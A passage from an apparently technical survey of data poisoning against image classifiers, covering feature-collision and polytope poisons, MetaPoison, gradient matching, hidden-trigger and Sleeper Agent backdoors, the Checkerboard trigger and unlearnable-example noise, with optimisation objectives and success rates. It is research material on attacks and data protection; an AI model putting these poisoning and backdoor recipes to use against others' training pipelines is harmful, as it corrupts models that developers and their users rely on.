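Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖₂² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖₂²

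under the same L-infinity limit. The loss now falls to zero only when the average of the poisons' features coincides with the target's.

This can look like a return to feature collision, but it is much less strict. Writing f̄ for the average of the poisons' features in one network,

Σⱼ ‖f(pⱼ) − f(t)‖₂² = k‖f̄ − f(t)‖₂² + Σⱼ ‖f(pⱼ) − f̄‖₂²

A feature collision with several poisons minimises the left side. Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first term on the right and does not constrain the second, which is the spread of the poisons around their own average. If two poisons have a single feature each, with values −3 and 3, and the target's value is 0, the collision loss is 18 and the Bullseye loss is 0.

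To check that centring was responsible for the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially against unfamiliar architectures, so skipping the search for weights does not fully explain the improvement. Skipping it also saves a lot of time. In one comparison, 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes with Bullseye Polytope and 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope.

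### Results on unseen networks

Both papers used nearly the same test. The developers start with a network trained on most of CIFAR-10 and train a new last layer on 500 further images, five of which are poisoned ships. The attacker wants the network to label one particular frog image as a ship, and each experiment repeated the attack for 50 frog images. The attacker builds the poisons using 18 surrogate networks with six architectures. Six of the eight victim networks shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but had different weights. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures that none of the surrogates used.

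Zhu and colleagues found that feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any of the eight networks, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. The main version of Bullseye Polytope improved on Convex Polytope by about seven percentage points on average, and its lead grew to about 27 points when the developers retrained every layer. In that setting, surrounding the target only in the last layer's feature space almost never worked, so both attacks applied their objectives at several depths of the network. Neither transferred to GoogLeNet, whose architecture differed considerably from those of the surrogates.

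These "unseen" victims were partly familiar, because the surrogates had been trained on the same images as the victims. When Aghakhani and colleagues gave the surrogates and victims separate training images, the success rates of both attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and Bullseye Polytope lost nearly all of its advantage. The frog-to-ship task also seems to have been a little easier than average, with a success rate of 47% compared with 41% across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

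The mathematical guarantee often doesn't apply in practice, because it assumes that the trained network labels the poisons as ships. In one set of runs with Bullseye Polytope, the network labeled only 84% of the poisons that way. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute most failures to real frog images whose features lie close to the target's. These keep the target, and sometimes a few of the poisons, in the frog class. Using ten poisons instead of five raised the success rate from 42.5% to 57.75%, even though the loss generally stayed the same. The extra poisons apparently help by outnumbering the frog images near the target.

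Both papers mostly set ε = 0.1 (25.5/255), about three times the common limit of 8/255. Aghakhani and colleagues admit that the noise is noticeable at that setting. With ε = 0.03, close to 8/255, their attack still succeeded 33% of the time with five poisons. But in independent re-tests with a limit of 8/255 and only one surrogate, the attack was far weaker against unknown networks.

Averaging can also make a poison less dependent on one photograph of the target. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced f(t) with the average features of several photographs of the same car from different angles, without increasing the number of poisons. With five photographs, the attack worked on about half of the views it had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph. This partly extends the attack from a single image to an object, but the test covered only 14 cars, each photographed as it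 rotated.

### Colliding with a trigger

A backdoor attacker wants to control any image that carries a trigger, so there is no single target to imitate. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made each poison collide with an image that already had the trigger on it. Suppose the attacker wants photographs of coffeepots with a small coloured patch to be labelled as deerhounds. If s̃ is a coffeepot with the patch pasted on and b is an ordinary deerhound, the poison solves

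minimise ‖f(x) − f(s̃)‖₂² subject to ‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε, with ε = 16/255 in most experiments

The poison looks like a deerhound and has the correct label. The patch doesn't appear in the training data, and the attacker reveals it only when the classifier is in use.

A poison that matched the features of one patched coffeepot photograph would work only for that photograph with the patch in that position. Saha and colleagues therefore draw new source images and patch positions at every iteration. They pair each poison with a nearby patched image in feature space, using each patched image once, and then take a projected gradient step to bring the two images in each pair closer together in that space. Over thousands of iterations, the poisons spread out among the features of the patched images.

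They tested this on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by retraining AlexNet's last layer to tell the two classes apart. They added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the attacker's chosen class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. A clean classifier recognised 98.7% of the patched source images, so the patch did not simply hide the object. The poisoned classifier recognised only 43.7% of them but was still 98.2% accurate on clean images. With the same number of poisons, BadNets, which uses visible patches and false labels, lowered recognition of patched images to 42.4%, so the attack with a hidden trigger was almost as effective here.

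The norm limit made little difference. Accuracy on patched images was 46.0% with ε = 8/255 and 42.2% with 32/255, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. Patch size mattered far more. Halving the patch's width raised accuracy to 63.0% and doubling it lowered accuracy to 11.8%, though a large patch may also cover the object. Making the classifier choose a specific wrong label out of many was harder than making it confuse two classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, 400 poisons produced the attacker's label 36% of the time.

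This attack, like the other collisions, weakens when the features can change. When Saha and colleagues used activations from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% with only the last layer retrained to 64.6% with the last three retrained. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that the attack does not work against networks trained from scratch, which start with random weights and so have no learned features for a poison to imitate.

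## Poisons that steer training from scratch

A network trained from scratch learns its own features, partly from the correctly labelled poisons. A feature collision that the attacker built in a surrogate network is therefore unlikely to hold in the new network.

*MetaPoison* reports that feature-collision poisons never worked against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, no matter how many poisons were used. But when Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into their own attack code, it succeeded in 1.25% of trials on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and in 52.5% on a six-layer network. The six-layer test also allowed twice the L-infinity radius (32/255 instead of 16/255), so depth may not explain the whole gap.

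### One optimisation inside another

To attack training from scratch, the attacker has to consider how the poisons change the weights. Let t be the target image, y′ the wrong label the attacker wants for it, F(x; θ) the output of a network with weights θ, and ℓ the loss, which measures how badly an output fits a label. The nested problem that De Gaspari and colleagues describe then becomes

choose δ to minimise ℓ(F(t; θ*(δ)), y′)

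where θ*(δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

with δ inside the L-infinity limit and the poison budget. The first line is the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained network gives the target the wrong label. The second line is ordinary training on N images.

An exact gradient would have to pass back through the whole training run, which *MetaPoison* puts at roughly 100,000 steps for its experiments. Each pass would produce only one update to the poisons, and numerical errors would build up along the way. The result would also fit only that run, because the developers' network will start from different random weights and see the images in a different order, and the attacker can't predict the weights or the order.

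### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison replaces the full training run with two steps. Starting from weights θ₀, it computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀, δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁, δ)

where L is the training loss on clean and poisoned images together and α is the learning rate. It then differentiates the adversarial loss at θ₂ with respect to the poisons' pixels, updates the pixels and projects them back inside their limits.

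Poisons built this way on a single network fit that network at one stage of training and fail on other networks or at other stages. MetaPoison therefore averages the gradient over 24 networks at different stages, from untrained to trained for 23 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After each update to the poisons, every network trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reaches the end of the schedule restarts from new random weights. In one comparison over 100 training runs, these restarts raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

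Two training steps are usually too few for the poisons to flip the target's label. In a test with poisoned frogs and an airplane target, the average adversarial loss after two steps fell from about 9 to about 4 as the attacker improved the poisons, but an attack succeeds only when the loss is below zero. The poisons work because the developers' network trains on them repeatedly, and their small effects accumulate. Plots of the network's features show the target moving towards the poisons' class over the epochs, although the poisons do not overlap the target as they would in a feature collision.

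With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across three architectures and two pairs of classes. Each rate came from ten target images and six newly trained networks per target. When poisoned dog images made up 0.5% of the training data, they also changed the label of a bird image in more than 15% of models from Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose training method is not public.

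For smaller budgets, these experiments mostly drew poisons at random from a common set of 5,000. In a direct test, 500 poisons drawn from such a set worked somewhat better than 500 built together. This helps an attacker who can't be sure that the developers will collect every poison.

The default training recipe was also fairly easy to attack. It left out random crops and flips, which most developers use, though adding them reduced success only moderately. When Geiping and colleagues re-ran MetaPoison against ResNet-18 with a more realistic recipe, it succeeded in 42.5% of trials at a radius of 16/255. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the lower figure, since all five MetaPoison researchers also worked on the re-test.

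### A separate limit on colour

MetaPoison changes each base image x in two ways:

poison = f(x) + δ

The second term is ordinary noise with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The function f changes colours, but it may not move any pixel by more than 0.04 along any axis of LUV, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour.

The colour function maps each colour to a new one regardless of where the pixel is, so two pixels of the same brown become the same new brown. If the function is smooth, similar browns shift by similar amounts, so a dog's coat may become slightly redder all over while every hair stays visible. Lighting and camera settings change photographs in much the same way, so a viewer without the original has little reason to suspect anything. Noise, by contrast, can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which makes smooth surfaces look grainy.

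A norm on pixel values doesn't capture this difference. If someone brightened a 32-by-32 photograph by 10 levels throughout, most people would still see an ordinary photograph. But the change to every value would exceed an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the L2 norm of the change would be 55.4 × 10/255, or about 2.17, which exceeds the matching L2 radius of 1.74.

A MetaPoison image can lie more than 8/255 from its base, because the noise is added on top of the colour change. Its usual results for training from scratch therefore don't apply to an L-infinity limit of 8/255. *MetaPoison* switched off the colour change for a comparison with Shafahi and colleagues' attack on a pretrained network. About 25 poisons were then enough for the attack to succeed every time, with none of the target image blended into the base images.

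### Matching the attacker's gradient

If an attacker could simply add the target image under the wrong label, training would compute the gradient of the adversarial loss each time it reached that image and move the weights against it. Geiping and colleagues build correctly labelled poisons that produce nearly the same gradient. Let

a = ∇θ ℓ(F(t; θ), y′)

p = Σᵢ ∇θ ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summed over the poisons

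The attack minimises

1 − (a · p) / (‖a‖₂‖p‖₂)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The attacker needs one network trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. The projected search runs for 250 updates from each of eight random starts. At each update, it applies random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons, because the developers will probably do the same. When developers did use such changes, the attack's success rate was 91.25% if the search had included them and 32.5% if it had not.

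A network with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose the attacker's gradient is a = (3, 4) and there are two poisons:

| | gradient of poison 1 | gradient of poison 2 | sum p | cosine with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the search | (2, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.14 |
| after the search | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | (4, 4) | 0.99 |

The finished poisons have cosines of only 0.78 and 0.80 with the attacker's direction, but their sum nearly matches it. If training moves the weights by −0.1p, or (−0.4, −0.4), the adversarial loss changes by about 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × (−0.4) = −2.8. Before the search, the same rule would have moved the weights by (−0.1, 0.1) and raised the loss by about 0.1.

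In real training, the clean images contribute to each step as well. If g is the gradient over all the images in a step, γ its angle to a, and α the learning rate, then for small steps

change in adversarial loss ≈ −α‖a‖₂‖g‖₂ cos γ

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number and the steps are small enough, the adversarial loss keeps falling and its gradient shrinks to zero. A zero gradient does not guarantee that the target receives the wrong label. The proof also needs the gradients to stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues found that the average alignment in each epoch stayed positive to the end of training in a poisoned ResNet-18, but turned negative after the first phase in an unpoisoned one.

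The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training. Minimising the squared distance between the gradients also matches their lengths, but it lowered success on ResNet-18 from 91.25% to 61.25%. In very narrow networks, squared distance worked better than the cosine.

### Success rates and poison budgets

Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on networks with the same architecture as the attacker's but new random weights:

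| dataset | poisons | radius | success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 16/255 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 8/255 | 45% |
| ImageNet | about 640 (0.05%) | 8/255 | 80% |

The second row comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where no earlier attack succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of three architectures. The 80% on ImageNet is eight successes out of ten targets, with one training run each.

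The attack did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though poisons made up a smaller share of the training set. Either of two differences could account for this. First, every poison belongs to the class whose label the attacker wants, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of about 1,300 images, so the attacker altered about half of one class, compared with a tenth of a class in CIFAR-10. Second, an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values, so the same L-infinity radius allows seven times the L2 change.

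Gradient matching has a clearer advantage in speed. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one GPU to poison ImageNet, while gradient matching took less than four hours.

The attack succeeds less often when one set of poisons is aimed at several targets. With 500 poisons and a radius of 16/255, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Poisons made on ResNet-18 with a radius of 8/255 worked on only 8% of targets against VGG11, an older architecture. Making them on a mixture of networks that included VGG11 raised this to 35%. Against Cloud AutoML, Geiping and colleagues raised the radius to 32/255 and tested one target, which received the attacker's label in one of five runs.

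### From one image to a trigger

Souri and colleagues turned gradient matching into a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent. If the attacker wants the model to label dogs with a small coloured patch as cats, a becomes the average gradient over many patched dog photographs with the label "cat". The poisons are cat photographs whose gradients line up with a. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the patch stays out of the training data, so the L-infinity limit doesn't apply to it and the attacker can make it as bright as they like.

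Matching an average over many images is harder than matching one. With the patch in a fixed corner, 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 succeeded on 19% of patched images. Moving the patch around at random during the search raised this to 34%. Souri and colleagues then added two further techniques:

- They poisoned the images with the largest training gradients, since these influence the weights most, and success rose to 63%.
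- They also retrained the surrogate network on the current poisons four times during the search, and success rose to 85%. Without retraining, the poisons fit a network that has only ever seen clean data, which is not what the developers will have.

The attack succeeded on 25% of patched images with 50 poisons and on 72% with 250. With 500 poisons and the tighter radius of 8/255, the success rate was 37%. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images at 16/255 gave a rate of 44%. These are averages, and success varied between pairs of classes from almost complete to very low. Success also falls when the surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's. Poisons made on ResNet-18 alone worked about 30% of the time on two other architectures.

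*Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) improved this transfer by optimising the trigger as well. It replaced the patch with a faint pattern over the whole image, which changes each pixel by at most 16/255 and already pushes a clean surrogate towards the wrong class. Poisons and triggers made on ResNet-18 then succeeded 82% of the time on VGG11 and 91% on MobileNetV2. Some of that success would probably occur without any poisoning, because the pattern can also mislead models trained on clean data.

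### Other views of the target and pretrained networks

Gradient matching is still a standard method. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, uses it as one of three representative targeted attacks, and *Checkerboard* (2026) lists it among the main ways to build clean-label backdoors. *SAGE* also cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains. That is a fifth of the share Geiping and colleagues poisoned in ImageNet, but in a dataset of 400 million images it would be 40,000 images.

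An attacker may also lack the exact photograph that the finished model will classify. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, built poisons from some photographs of a car and tested them on views that the attacker had not used. They ran a similar test with different birds of one species. All the networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned within a bound of 16/255. This is a harder test than Aghakhani and colleagues' earlier experiment with rotating cars, where the poisons targeted transfer learning.

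With the cosine objective, the attack succeeded on 82% of new car views on ResNet-18 and on 60% of new birds. Chen and colleagues then multiplied the objective by the squared distance between the gradients, so that the poisons had to match the gradient's length as well as its direction, and the rates rose to 90% and 71%. Averaged over four architectures and both kinds of target, success was 52% with the cosine, 68% with the distance alone and 73% with the product. Most of the gain therefore came from matching length, although this had weakened the attack on a single image. Retraining the surrogate also helped with varied views but lowered success on single images in the standard benchmark, from 52% to 38% on ResNet-18.

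The improved attack also transferred to LeViT-384, a newer design with the attention layers common in recent image models, where poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 61% of the time. But the attack was still sensitive to the training recipe. When the attacker allowed for random crops and flips but the developers didn't use them, success on new views of the car fell from 90% to 34%.

Developers who start from a pretrained network are also vulnerable, at least at larger radii. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, used real objects as triggers, such as sunglasses that make a face-recognition model mistake one person for another. They poisoned 5% of the second person's photographs. At 16/255, gradient matching succeeded on 85% to 99% of images across five pairs of people. At 8/255, it succeeded on at most 23% for four of the pairs. For the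 fifth pair it succeeded on 97%, but the model already confused those two people in 26% of sunglasses photographs without poisoning.

Feature matching did much worse on the same faces. Outside the unusual pair, it succeeded at most 18% of the time at 16/255, and MetaPoison failed completely on those four pairs. Dao and colleagues gave all the methods the same optimiser, learning rate and number of iterations, which may not have suited MetaPoison. A second test used a tennis ball beside a cat as the trigger and a network trained on ImageNet. Even with 10% of the chosen class poisoned at 16/255, gradient matching succeeded on only 10% to 36% of images. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes, which a face-recognition model relies on, while a tennis ball leaves the cat fully visible.

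## Small perturbations that change which features a model learns

A network can fit its training data with any feature that predicts the labels. If every photograph of a ship had a faint stripe that no other photograph had, a network could fit the data just as well by detecting the stripe as by recognising ships. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. An attacker who can slightly alter training images can make the real features harder to use, or add a shortcut that is easier to use.

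The usual training loss helps explain why this works. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the loss is −log p, and raising that label's score reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p. For an image that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence, this rate is one-fiftieth of what it is at 50%. Once an easy feature has made the network confident, training does little to make it learn a harder one. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* similarly argues that a network learns simple signals early but may learn complicated ones only after it has found useful features in the images themselves.

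### Making the real features harder to use

A trigger alone does little when every label is correct, so in their label-consistent backdoor Turner and colleagues first perturb the image, for example an airplane, to make it hard to recognise. For an image x with label y, they look for the image x′ that solves

maximise ℓ(F(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ radius

where F is a separate, already trained network. They then stamp the trigger on the result and keep the label "airplane". They don't update the perturbation while the victim trains.

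The separate network had itself gone through adversarial training. Large perturbations made using such networks tend to look like objects from other classes. At the smallest L2 radius, an ordinary network worked about as well, but at twice that radius it did much worse.

Turner and colleagues compared six radii on CIFAR-10 airplanes:

| norm | radius, 0–255 scale | radius, 0–1 scale | average change per value (root mean square) | appearance |
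|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 300 | 1.18 | up to 5.4 levels | plausible |
| L2 | 600 | 2.35 | up to 10.8 levels | a few look mislabelled |
| L2 | 1,200 | 4.71 | up to 21.7 levels | obvious distortion |
| L-infinity | 8 | 0.03 | up to 8 levels | plausible |
| L-infinity | 16 | 0.06 | up to 16 levels | a few look mislabelled |
| L-infinity | 32 | 0.13 | up to 32 levels | obvious distortion |

With 75 poisoned airplane images, or 0.15% of the training set, the two larger radii in each norm gave success rates above 70%. The trigger alone almost never worked with that many images. The experiment doesn't compare the norms on equal terms, because each L2 radius is only about two-thirds of the size that would match the corresponding L-infinity radius. Turner and colleagues chose the L2 radius of 300 for tests on all ten classes. With at least 75 poisoned images, attacks at that radius succeeded more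 often than the trigger alone on almost every class.

Turner and colleagues also tried blending airplanes towards other classes with an image generator, which was less effective, and adding random noise, which helped in small amounts and hurt in large ones. They suggest that hiding the airplane is not quite enough, and that the poisoned image also needs evidence for a wrong class, because the trigger will have to outweigh such evidence at test time.

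Suppose the network adds up evidence and labels an image "airplane" if the total is positive. An airplane perturbed to look like a bird to the network might contribute −3, so the trigger must contribute more than 3 for the network to fit the label. If the perturbation only removed the evidence for an airplane, the image would contribute 0 and a trigger contributing 1 would be enough. But that trigger would fail on a real bird that contributes −3, because the total would still be negative.

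When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the chosen class, accuracy on clean images fell by up to ten percentage points. The network relied entirely on the trigger to recognize that class, so it mislabelled images of the class that lacked the trigger. At lower poisoning rates, enough unmarked images remained for the network to learn the class's ordinary features as well as the trigger.

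### A trigger outside the limit

The radius in this attack limits the perturbation but not the trigger, which Turner and colleagues add afterwards. Their standard trigger is a black-and-white, three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom-right corner. It replaces 27 pixel values and can change each by up to 255 levels, so the L2 norm of the change can reach 255 × √27, or about 1,325. That is more than four times the radius of 300, so a poisoned image with this trigger can lie far outside the attack's stated limit.

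They also tested a fainter trigger that raises or lowers the existing pixel values by a fixed amount. With a change of 32 levels, its L2 norm is about 166, and it worked on all ten classes when at least 300 images carried it. In a test on dogs, faint triggers almost never worked with 20 or 75 images. Random crops and flips weakened the attack because they can remove or move the pattern in the corner, but putting the pattern in all four corners restored its success.

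The hidden-trigger backdoor and Sleeper Agent keep the trigger out of the training data, so their norm limits cover the entire change made to each poisoned image.

### A trigger that is easy to learn

*Checkerboard* puts the trigger in the training images but keeps it within an L-infinity limit. The trigger pattern is chosen to stand out as much as possible from the natural variation in photographs, not to hide the real features.

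Suppose clean images vary around an average with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much pixel values vary and how they vary together. Adding the same pattern αδ to every image moves the whole cloud of images by αδ. A given shift is easier to detect in a direction in which natural images vary little. The paper measures this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, the squared distance between two averages divided by the spread around them, and finds that the best linear test achieves

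(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The attacker could estimate Σ from data, but Checkerboard replaces it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. If gᵢ is the change at pixel i, the same for red, green and blue and between −1 and 1, the problem becomes

maximise λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum covers all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and λ and β are positive. No squared difference can exceed 4 and no gᵢ² can exceed 1. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 reaches all these maximums at once, so no other pattern can score higher. The attacker needs no surrogate network and no search.

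With a limit of 10/255, the trigger makes pixels alternately ten levels lighter and ten levels darker. Apart from any clipping at black or white, this puts the poison at a corner of the L-infinity cube, with an L2 norm of about 2.17. The paper reports these success rates:

| dataset | poisons | share of dataset | share of chosen class | radius | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.7% |
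| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10/255 | 96.4% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16/255 | 83.8% |

Even with a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image, the attack succeeded 74.4% of the time. The trigger pattern alone doesn't account for this, because a network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to only 5.2% of images with the trigger. The attack was weaker on ViT-Small, a network built on attention layers, where it succeeded 35.8% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.6% with 100.

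Under the same limit and with the same 20 images, the label-consistent backdoor succeeded 0.57% of the time. Turner and colleagues' own faint triggers also had almost no effect with 20 images, which makes this result less surprising. The comparison is good evidence that Checkerboard needs fewer poisons, but it doesn't mean that the older attack fails with larger budgets.

The derivation proves only that the checkerboard is the best pattern for one measure of separation under one assumption about photographs. *Checkerboard* leaves it to experiments to show whether networks learn that pattern fastest.

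### Noise that leaves little to learn

People who make unlearnable data usually perturb every training image and use no trigger. They want the network to do well on the perturbed images and badly on clean ones. Optimizing for this directly would again require differentiating through a whole training run, so the main methods use simpler objectives or fixed rules.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed error-minimising noise. Since an image with a very low loss has little influence on training, they add noise that lowers the loss in advance:

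minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ min over δᵢ of ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The algorithm alternates between a few steps of ordinary training and a round of updates to the noise, clipping the noise to the limit each time. It stops when the network's error on the perturbed images falls below a set threshold. The number of training steps has to be small, presumably because a network that had already learned the real features would have little error left for the noise to reduce.

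A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed version of CIFAR-10 reached 19.9% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.8% after training on clean data. Noise made with ResNet-18 also worked on other architectures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 12.2%.

Huang and colleagues also added the same noise to every image in a class, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 16.4%. Even random noise can work when it is shared this way, because a pattern that appears in every ship image and no others is an obvious shortcut for the model. However, a developer could largely avoid the effect of random noise by stopping training after about 15 epochs, while error-minimising noise worked throughout training. Shared noise is also easier to detect, since averaging the images of a class recovers it.

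### Features from the wrong class

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite and raised the loss. They take a network with weights θ* already trained on clean data and solve

maximise Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

This is the same objective that Turner and colleagues use to make airplanes hard to recognise, but applied to the whole dataset and without a trigger. A ResNet-18 trained on the result classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise under the same limit left accuracy at 90.5%.

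To do worse than chance, a network must have learned something wrong. Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise contains real features of other classes. If the noise adds cat features to photographs labelled "dog", the network learns that cat features mean "dog" and then labels clean cats as dogs. Several of their tests support this:

- The network fitted 99.99% of the perturbed training images but got only 6.2% of the clean originals right, so it had learned plenty from the data.
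- When they pushed every class towards one chosen wrong class, the trained network confused the same pairs of classes.
- When they relabelled each perturbed image with the wrong class that the original network saw in it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.7%.

Choosing a specific wrong class to push images towards mattered more on ImageNet. With a limit of 8/255, noise that only raised the loss reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, but noise that pushed each class towards its own wrong class reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that unguided noise pushes images towards only a few of the 1,000 classes, so the noise is a poor predictor of the correct label and the network can ignore it.

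Huang and colleagues had earlier reported that error-maximising noise made separately for each image doesn't stop a network from learning. Their search for the noise took 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also allowed for random crops and flips. A weaker search may explain the earlier failure, but Fowl and colleagues found that a wide range of search settings worked, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved.

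### Noise from a fixed rule

If the noise only has to be an easy shortcut, it need not come from a trained network at all. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* generates each value from the p values before it:

x_t = β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} + … + β_p x_{t−p}

The method starts with two rows and two columns of random numbers. It then slides a 3×3 pixel window across the image, using eight values to compute the ninth, and cuts off the random border before scaling the noise to a chosen L2 norm. Each class has its own coefficients β for each colour channel. Two ship images have different noise because they start from different random numbers, but the noise in both is generated with the same coefficients.

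A simpler example in one dimension shows why a network can detect the rule. Suppose the noise for ships follows the rule "twice the last value minus the one before", which gives 1, 3, 5, 7, and the noise for frogs follows "the average of the last two values", which might give 4, 8, 6, 7. A test for ship noise is to double the middle of any three consecutive values and subtract the other two. The ship sequence gives 0 and 0, while the frog sequence gives 6 and −3. Convolutional networks are well suited to this test because they compute small weighted sums like this one across an image. The paper describes a three-layer network with hand-set weights that sorts such noise perfectly.

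CIFAR-10 experiments used an L2 radius of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image, this gives a root-mean-square change of

255 × 1/√3,072 ≈ 4.6 levels out of 255

An L-infinity limit of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.74, so this noise changes the image a little over half as much in total as the other methods are allowed to. Clean accuracy was 11.75%. Halving the noise's radius, to about 2.3 levels, raised accuracy only to 14.3%, probably because shrinking the noise doesn't alter the relation between neighbouring values.

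A later comparison by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, trained ResNet-18 on all three kinds of noise and came to a different ranking:

| noise | limit in the original test | clean accuracy, original test | clean accuracy, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| error-minimising | L-infinity, 8/255 | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| adversarial, chosen wrong class | L-infinity, 8/255 | 7.25% | 26.2% |
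| autoregressive | L2, 1 | 11.75% | 10.6% |

Adversarial noise went from the most effective method to the least effective. Differences in training or in how each group made the noise may explain this, so small gaps between methods in different papers mean little. All three methods still made the data nearly useless for ordinary training.

### When some images stay clean

A shortcut makes a network fail on clean images only if the network hasn't also learned the real features of the objects. Clean training images lack the noise, so the shortcut doesn't help the network fit them. Their loss stays high until the network learns the real features, which it can then use on clean test images.

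Each row of this table compares a network trained only on the clean part of CIFAR-10 with one trained on the clean and perturbed parts together:

| noise | clean share of the data | accuracy, clean part only | accuracy, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| error-minimising | 20% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| adversarial | 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| adversarial | 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| autoregressive | 20% | 87.9% | 83.3% |
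| autoregressive | 5% | 75.0% | 62.7% |

Leaving a fifth of the images clean raises accuracy from below 20% to above 80%. But adding 40,000 images with error-minimising noise to 10,000 clean ones improved accuracy by less than three percentage points, and adding images with autoregressive noise lowered it. A data owner may be content with this, since a developer gains almost nothing by taking the perturbed images.

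Backdoors need far fewer poisoned images than unlearnable noise does because the attacker adds the shortcut, the trigger, to inputs again when the model is in use. The network can still learn the real features, as long as it also learns to give the trigger more weight. Unlearnable noise is absent from clean test images, so it can do harm only if it kept the network from learning the real features during training.

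For the same reason, a data owner who controls every example of one class can make that class unlearnable. When Huang and colleagues perturbed all the bird images in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified clean birds but handled the other classes almost normally. They also perturbed the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition dataset. The trained model recognised clean photographs of those people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% figure to 8% with adversarial noise.

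This protection is limited. Huang and colleagues found that the same kind of model could still determine fairly accurately whether two photographs showed the same protected person. It had learned to compare faces from thousands of other people, and perturbing 50 people's photographs couldn't prevent that. A company that obtained a few clean photographs of a protected person could probably train its model to recognise that person.

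Adversarial training also restores much of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 83% in Fowl and colleagues' test. To counter this defence, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) uses noise that minimises the adversarial training loss.

### Watermarks for honest users

A researcher with permission to use an unlearnable dataset could train on it without realising why the model fails. Zhu and colleagues propose that owners add a hidden watermark and give approved users a secret key. The key ζ is a list with one number for each pixel value, and the user computes

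ζᵀx = ζ₁x₁ + ζ₂x₂ + … + ζ_d x_d

A total above a set threshold means the image has the watermark. The owner could also give approved users a program that subtracts the noise.

The watermark changes q of the pixel values by up to ε_w each, in the directions that raise this sum. If the key's entries are +1 or −1, the sum rises by up to qε_w. If the owner adds the watermark to images that already contain poison limited to ε_p, the total L-infinity limit is ε_w + ε_p. An owner who makes both the poison and the watermark can put them on separate pixel values, which reduces the total limit to the larger of ε_w and ε_p.

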